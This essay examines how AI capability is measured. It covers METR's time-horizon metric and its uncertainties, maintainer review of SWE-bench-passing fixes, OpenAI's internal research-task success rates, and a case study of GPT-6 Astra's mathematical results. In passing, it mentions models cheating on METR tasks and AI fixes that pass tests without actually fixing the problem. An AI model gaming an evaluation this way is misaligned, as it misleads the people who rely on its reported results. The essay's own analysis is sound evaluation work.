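METR designed its time horizon metric for longer jobs. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that models struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, and found that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. But according to the same post, these models still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

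To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a person with the right expertise, usually by timing people. It runs the model on the same tasks. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\right)}$$

Here $t$ is the human working time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

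The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original results for that model: 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to recover $\beta$. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 289 - \ln 27} = \frac{1.386}{2.371} \approx 0.58$$

The whole curve follows from this.

| Human time for the task | Implied chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
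|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by only a third. If the model had a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human, then with the same 50% horizon of 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes instead of 27. So length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard for it. The model fails some half-hour tasks and completes some eight-hour ones, and the curve averages over them.

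A horizon of 289 minutes means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks *like METR's* that take a skilled person nearly five hours. People often misread it as the time the model spent working, or as a sign that the model can do whatever an employee does in that time. The same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds for 99% success, but that figure is too unreliable to use, since one or two badly written tasks could easily account for a 1% failure rate.

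The choice of success rate also affects how much progress there seems to be. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had recorded, but The Decoder notes that its 27-minute horizon at 80% was about the same as that of older models.

### How firm the time horizons are

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. METR (2026) reports that the horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 138 to 214 for GPT-5, but fell from 8.5 to 3.6 for one version of GPT-4. The new figures mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes and narrowed to 170 to 729 with the new tasks.

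The new tasks also changed the estimated trend. With the old tasks, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, or grown about tenfold a year. With the new ones, it had doubled every 89 days, or grown about 17-fold a year. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the most likely reason for the change is that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. If extended for three years, the old trend would multiply the current horizon by about 1,000, and the new one by about 5,000.

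The human completion times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Such estimates can be badly wrong, and even the software developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the people timed were also a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and concludes that it's hard to say what of substance the results show.

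That goes too far, because errors in the human times affect the horizons and their growth differently. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, $\ln t$ increases by the same amount for all of them, so every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by varying the human times in METR's data in several ways. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

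METR bases each task's length on how long it took the people who finished it. This probably makes hard tasks look too short, because slower people tend to give up. When ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because that would understate the length of those tasks in particular, and therefore the horizons of recent models. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this and has asked METR for it.

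By early 2026, there were also too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Estimating where a curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending only on how METR counted cheating.

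### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report covers publicly available models, which outsiders can also test, unlike the unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic earlier that month.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added some tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Progress has remained exponential on tasks that software can check. The additions partly address the worry about the old collection running out of hard tasks, but human times are harder to establish for very long tasks because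 few experts will spend several weeks on a timed exercise.

The open-ended tasks reveal more about real work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require a sense of what is worth doing or what makes an argument good, and neither has an answer key to train on, so it would not be surprising if models' judgement lagged behind their programming and mathematics.

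There is evidence that models' judgement is improving. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". According to the same press account, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These descriptions can both be true if the bar is lower than the level at which METR would adopt a design, but the comparison with the bar is more informative because it shows the change over the year.

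Such ratings are much harder to turn into a trend. Experts have to read every design, they may disagree, and a step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be measured in hours or percentage points. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that the models fell short but welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

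OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers provide similar evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that those working on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a few people, and it's often hard to say who came up with an idea in a conversation.

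### Code that passes and code that maintainers would merge

In ordinary programming, too, work can pass a check without being good. A project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge a change into the program, might still reject a fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests, because they care about more than tests.

In a study published in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 repairs written by AI. The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human repairs and approved only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers are evidently inconsistent or have become stricter, so METR measured AI approval rates against 68% rather than 100%. An AI model with a raw approval rate of 34% would therefore get 50%.

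Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. A news item, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), attributes the rejections to poor code quality and broken conventions. Those were common reasons, but some of the rejected repairs damaged other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

A model that passes 80% of the benchmark's problems might therefore write code that a maintainer would merge for only about 40% of them. This is a rough estimate, because the repairs came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers came from only three projects. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR did not call the result a fundamental limit on what the models could do. Adding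 a line to the prompt might prevent some of the complaints, such as those about breaking the project's formatting rules.

Suppose the same discount applied to METR's own tasks and made half of Opus 4.5's passes unusable at every task length. The model would then produce usable work on 40% of tasks that take 27 minutes. It would have no 50% time horizon, because even a perfect pass rate would give only 50% usable work. Nobody has measured whether the discount applies to these tasks, but the example shows how much the horizon depends on what counts as success.

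### OpenAI's own research tasks

Instead of running a benchmark, a company can study what happens to the tasks its staff give a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's researchers and their coding agents.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's equation allows these figures to be compared with benchmark results. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 should succeed about 58% of the time at the middle of the shorter range and 48% at the middle of the longer one. OpenAI's agents of October 2026 did worse on OpenAI's tasks, although they used models released most of a year later. OpenAI's tasks are probably harder than METR's tasks of the same length, since hardly anyone believes the newer models are weaker.

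The success rates also differ greatly by type of work, so length alone would be a poor guide for a researcher deciding what to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to customers. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

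Fitting a curve to the two points for each month gives rough time horizons. If each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are not enough to fit a curve reliably, especially at 80%, which lies far outside the measured range. But if the pattern is real, the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

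### Naam's critique and the replies to it

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the famous charts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks and leave out the mess of real work because software has to be able to judge success. Using OpenAI's figures and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon, he gets a horizon at 80% success of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.

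He compares these with the horizons that the benchmarks would predict. In METR's sample, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to about five more points on the Epoch index, so a newer model's index can be used to estimate its horizon when nobody has measured it. The predicted horizon for OpenAI is nearly nine hours, 33 times the 16 minutes he finds there. For Google, the prediction is 41 times what he finds. He adds that the gap is growing. By the same rule, a rise of 14 index points a year should roughly triple the horizon between March and October. The rough calculation above gives growth of 2.6 times at 50% success, which is fairly close, but only 1.3 times at 80%, which supports his claim that the gap is growing.

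Naam's factor of 33 combines several things, some of which he acknowledges. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the code, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to its own researchers, so a task it lists as two hours might count as 20 on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be a factor of about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, or around two doublings. That would still be a considerable overestimate.

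Some failures on real tasks aren't the model's fault, either. Researchers give agents ambiguous instructions, ask for things that turn out to be impossible, and provide tools that break. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for this, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Someone who wants to know what the model can do should leave out the impossible tasks, but a manager planning next month's work should count them, because some of that work will turn out to be impossible too.

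The most difficult reply is that the choice of tasks can affect the results. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers decide each day what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement. Suppose half of the delegated tasks are monitoring jobs, with a success rate of 79%, and half are serving code, with a success rate of 25%. The average is 52%. If the researchers learn from experience and make monitoring three-quarters of what they delegate, the average rises to 66% without any change in the model.

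Task selection can also make a model's progress look smaller than it is. Researchers who come to trust a model may give it harder problems of the same length, and its success rate will then rise more slowly than its ability, or even fall. This could explain the nearly flat 80% horizon even if nothing is wrong with the benchmarks, but OpenAI's published averages aren't enough to tell whether it does. A company could find out by drawing a random sample from all the tasks its staff face, before anyone decides which to delegate, and giving the same sample to successive models.

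Naam is right that nobody should expect a model with "nine hours" on a chart to do nine hours of a particular employee's work. His data are weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because they cover a changing mix of tasks over a few months and depend heavily on the choice of 80%. METR uses the same tasks for each model, which makes its results better for measuring change but worse for predicting what will happen in an office.

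### When an unreliable model is still worth using

OpenAI's staff use the agents constantly despite a success rate of 46%. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the company's public prices. When a survey asked 101 research staff about a hypothetical trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees, in informal polls, estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12-fold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

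There is a simpler reason why low success rates can be compatible with heavy use. Suppose that a task would take a researcher $T$ hours, that briefing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ hours, and that the researcher does the task alone if the agent fails. With a success rate of $p$, delegating takes $c + (1-p)T$ hours on average, which is less than $T$ whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{T}$$

If a task takes three hours and briefing the agent and checking its work take half an hour, using the agent saves time on average at any success rate above 17%. At 46%, the average time falls from three hours to about two. An 80% horizon is the wrong measure for this researcher, though it matters much more to someone who wants to leave the agent unattended.

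The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, which raises $c$. If checking serving code properly takes an hour of a three-hour task, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time to be worth using, and OpenAI's agents succeeded 25% of the time.

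## A worked example: can GPT-6 Astra do research mathematics?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that the model had "already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics". People could easily shorten this to "Astra can do research mathematics", which might mean any of these claims:

- It solves hard problems whose answers are already known.
- It sometimes solves open problems, which nobody has solved before.
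- It solves open problems often and cheaply enough to be useful.
- It can carry out research unaided.

Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the others, since a student can solve every exercise in a difficult textbook without proving anything new.

### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run Python code, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. Only the answer is graded, so a model that works out a few cases by computer and guesses the general pattern gets full credit if the guess is right.

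Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. This matches 40 right answers out of 41, whereas 42 out of 43 would be 97.7%. There are 43 problems, but Epoch has made two of them public and normally calculates scores from the other 41. The difference hardly matters, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 99.6% for 40 of 41 and from 88% to 99.6% for 42 of 43. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that later in September Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before.

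The score comes from a corrected version of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. If the errors caused right answers to all 19 of those problems to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4.

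When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. Comparing this with 97.6% exaggerates the progress, because the faulty problems held the old score down. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 would have solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, as well as the three it may have solved already, it would have scored about 35% on the new version. Running that model on the corrected problems would show how much the corrections raise its score.

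There is also a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20. Seven problems were later removed, so at least 13 of the held-out ones remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 held-out problems. If Epoch has kept those from OpenAI since, training on the other problems can't explain the score. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, did better on the held-out problems (55%) than on the ones OpenAI had seen (25%), according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, although the gap could be luck.

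### Early claims about open problems

An early claim that a model had solved open problems was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

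Finding those papers was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But finding them was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, not that it could prove anything new. It is easiest to mistake a found solution for a new one when the problem is obscure, because the solution may already be in a paper that nobody connected with the question.

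Genuine solutions followed within months. In January 2026, Tao confirmed the first one that an AI had found on its own. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts on Erdős problems, which at the time showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems, which it had obtained with an internal version of Astra. They came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement asks the same question as the original problem, and that none of the ten results had been through peer review. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company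 had tried other major problems without success, but that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many, how much people had helped, or what the failures had cost. If the proofs are right, the ten results show that Astra can solve some open problems, but not how often it succeeds.

### Astra on 68 open problems

On 1 September Epoch AI published a test of whether a model can do research mathematics. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked his favourites from the 652 problems still unsolved on his site before anyone ran the test. Each problem had to be one whose solution, if a human produced it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The test has 68 conjectures from 65 problems because a few of the problems have several parts.

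The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access and no human help, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly the statement Epoch supplied, so false passes should be very rare even without an answer key.

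Epoch ran five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. So the same model scored 97.6% on one FrontierMath test and 3% on another. The second test is harder in several ways, since it requires a full proof, in a demanding format, of a conjecture that no human has proved.

One of Astra's two solutions concerns graphs, networks of points joined by lines. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that joined points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which every finite part needs only two colours once a few lines are removed. They suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours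 are always enough.

A lead of two conjectures to none is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, with each conjecture solved by only one model, the same model would solve both half the time. But Epoch later ran Astra on these two conjectures again. Counting every attempt, Astra solved one six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so its success on them is unlikely to have been luck. The other models tried each conjecture only once.

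The score also depends on the budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used Sol's, which were about half as high. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the attempts that ran out of money had really spent $545 to $572. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the true prices. This excluded a third solution, which had cost $405 and disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The correction isn't perfect, because Astra planned its work around a budget that looked larger than it was.

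### How the denominator changes the result

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, and the computing cost more than $220,000. Someone reporting these results could choose among several success rates.

| What they count | Successes | Total | Rate |
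|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved under the test's rules | 2 | 68 | 3% |
| Conjectures solved in the same run with nearly twice the budget | 3 | 68 | 4% |
| Conjectures solved in at least one attempt | 5 | 68 | 7% |
| Attempts at the five conjectures it solved | 14 | 20 | 70% |

All four are accurate, but the last one leaves out every conjecture that Astra never solved. Readers get a similarly incomplete picture when a company announces only its successes. The company could also truthfully say that Astra settled one of Erdős's problems for $47, the cost of its cheapest success. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, and nearly all of the $220,000 went on failed attempts.

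Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the cost of a solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by a 3% success rate. They suggest this may be modest for an important open problem, and I think that's fair, since it is much less than a mathematician's annual salary. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two successes. The Wilson interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 10%, which gives a range of about $3,000 to $37,000 per solution.

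A more serious problem is that nobody can keep buying solutions at that price. Another $20,000 would probably pay for the same two solutions again, because Astra seems to solve those two conjectures nearly every time. Epoch ran it two to five times on each of 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, and all 172 attempts failed. Across all attempts, the average cost was at least $44,000 per conjecture solved. A mathematician who spends $300 on one particular problem might have a very good chance of getting a solution or almost none, and wouldn't know which in advance.

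### Why open problems are not a random sample

The 3% applies to Bloom's list, and other lists could give very different rates. Open problems are the ones people have already failed to solve. By August 2026, AI systems had also solved some of the problems most within their reach, including three famous ones that Bloom would presumably have put on his list otherwise. The remaining problems get harder as this continues, so a later model could score lower on a new list of open problems even if it were better at mathematics.

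Bloom's method also made the list harder, because he looked for the most difficult and interesting problems that remained. Many Erdős problems that AI solved earlier had been largely forgotten and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. A company that tries its model on thousands of problems will find more like these.

The conjectures aren't independent either. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, and Bloom says one new insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise him. Erdős's interests covered only part of mathematics, so the test is weak evidence of ability in other fields, such as algebraic geometry.

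The Lean requirement probably makes the score understate Astra's mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. Astra may have found correct arguments that it didn't have the resources to formalise. An expert could look for these by reading the logs of the failed attempts.

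Some of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve were solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, in fields from geometry to computer science. They came from an internal model that OpenAI hadn't released or named, so they aren't evidence about Astra.

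They do reveal something about what AI can achieve. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, which would make the success rate about 9%. But the 372 counted as successes include partial solutions, and OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish. Without the full list of 4,000 problems, nobody can tell whether they were easier than Bloom's. OpenAI says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, but that average leaves out the thousands of failures.

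Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November.

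Experts can't have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in a day, so three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is very low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the majority that have no Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Some of the manuscripts are so badly written that they are very hard to check. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on one prominent result, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. As of late November, nobody had verified the proof. According to 72news.ru, a number theorist whose work the proof simplifies said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

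A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt either. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem, but readers can't rely on it to verify the paper's argument.

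### Results from late 2026

More results came out in the following weeks, but none came from the version of GPT-6 Astra that customers use. On 26 October OpenAI said that one of its models had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it, so outsiders can't yet give the claim much weight.

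The best-supported result came from Anthropic. On 20 November its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day, using several independent checkers. But the model used was an internal version of Claude, and it had expert help. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

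Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports early results for Astra's successor on a test in which models translate research-level results into Lean. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of the 56 tasks, one more than Claude Fable 5.2. The theorem in the headline already had a proof, published in 2006. The model produced the first proof of it that a computer could check, and took a different route from the original. If the newer model is better at formalisation, it may do better on Bloom's list without being any better at finding proofs.

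Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) reports a claim by a project called LuminaBench. Comparing the 15 claimed solutions with GPT-6 Astra's 2 out of 68 requires knowing how many problems the project tried and how hard they were.

### Research without human help

Astra had no human help during its attempts on Bloom's list, but people had done part of the research beforehand. Bloom had chosen questions that mathematicians already considered important, and Astra received each one as a precise formal statement. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that in his own work, discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

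Someone also has to explain what a proof means. Bloom wrote informal accounts of Astra's five solutions, and recast one in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He regards these accounts as placeholders until experts write proper papers. He also thinks it will take time to judge how new the ideas are, because a small change to a known method can solve even a famous problem.

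There is a hint that OpenAI's unreleased model may do more of this work. Infobae reports that some questions in the October manuscripts were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected the model had. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this from *Scientific American*. Even if the mathematicians are right, this would be evidence about the unreleased model, not GPT-6 Astra, and someone would still have to judge whether the questions were worth asking.

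The First Proof project comes closer to ordinary research because it uses problems that arose in mathematicians' own work and that they had solved but not published. In its second round, thirty referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing the source of each, and considered novelty and clarity as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Because people chose the problems, this did not test unaided research. An evaluator could test that by giving Astra a field and a budget, letting it choose its own question, and having referees compare its papers with human ones. No such test of Astra seems to exist.

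| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Main evidence | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves hard problems with known answers | 97.6% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 | Only the final answers counted, so some may be good guesses | Strong |
| It sometimes solves open problems | Five of Bloom's 68 conjectures, all with Lean proofs | Experts haven't yet judged how new the ideas are | Strong |
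| It does so often and cheaply enough to be useful | 2 of 68 within $300 each, or about $10,000 per solution | Two successes give only a rough rate, and most of the other conjectures resisted repeated attempts | Moderate for someone who would welcome any solution on the list, weak for someone with one problem in mind |
| It can carry out research unaided | No human help during the attempts on Bloom's list | People chose the questions and are still working out what the proofs mean | Very weak |
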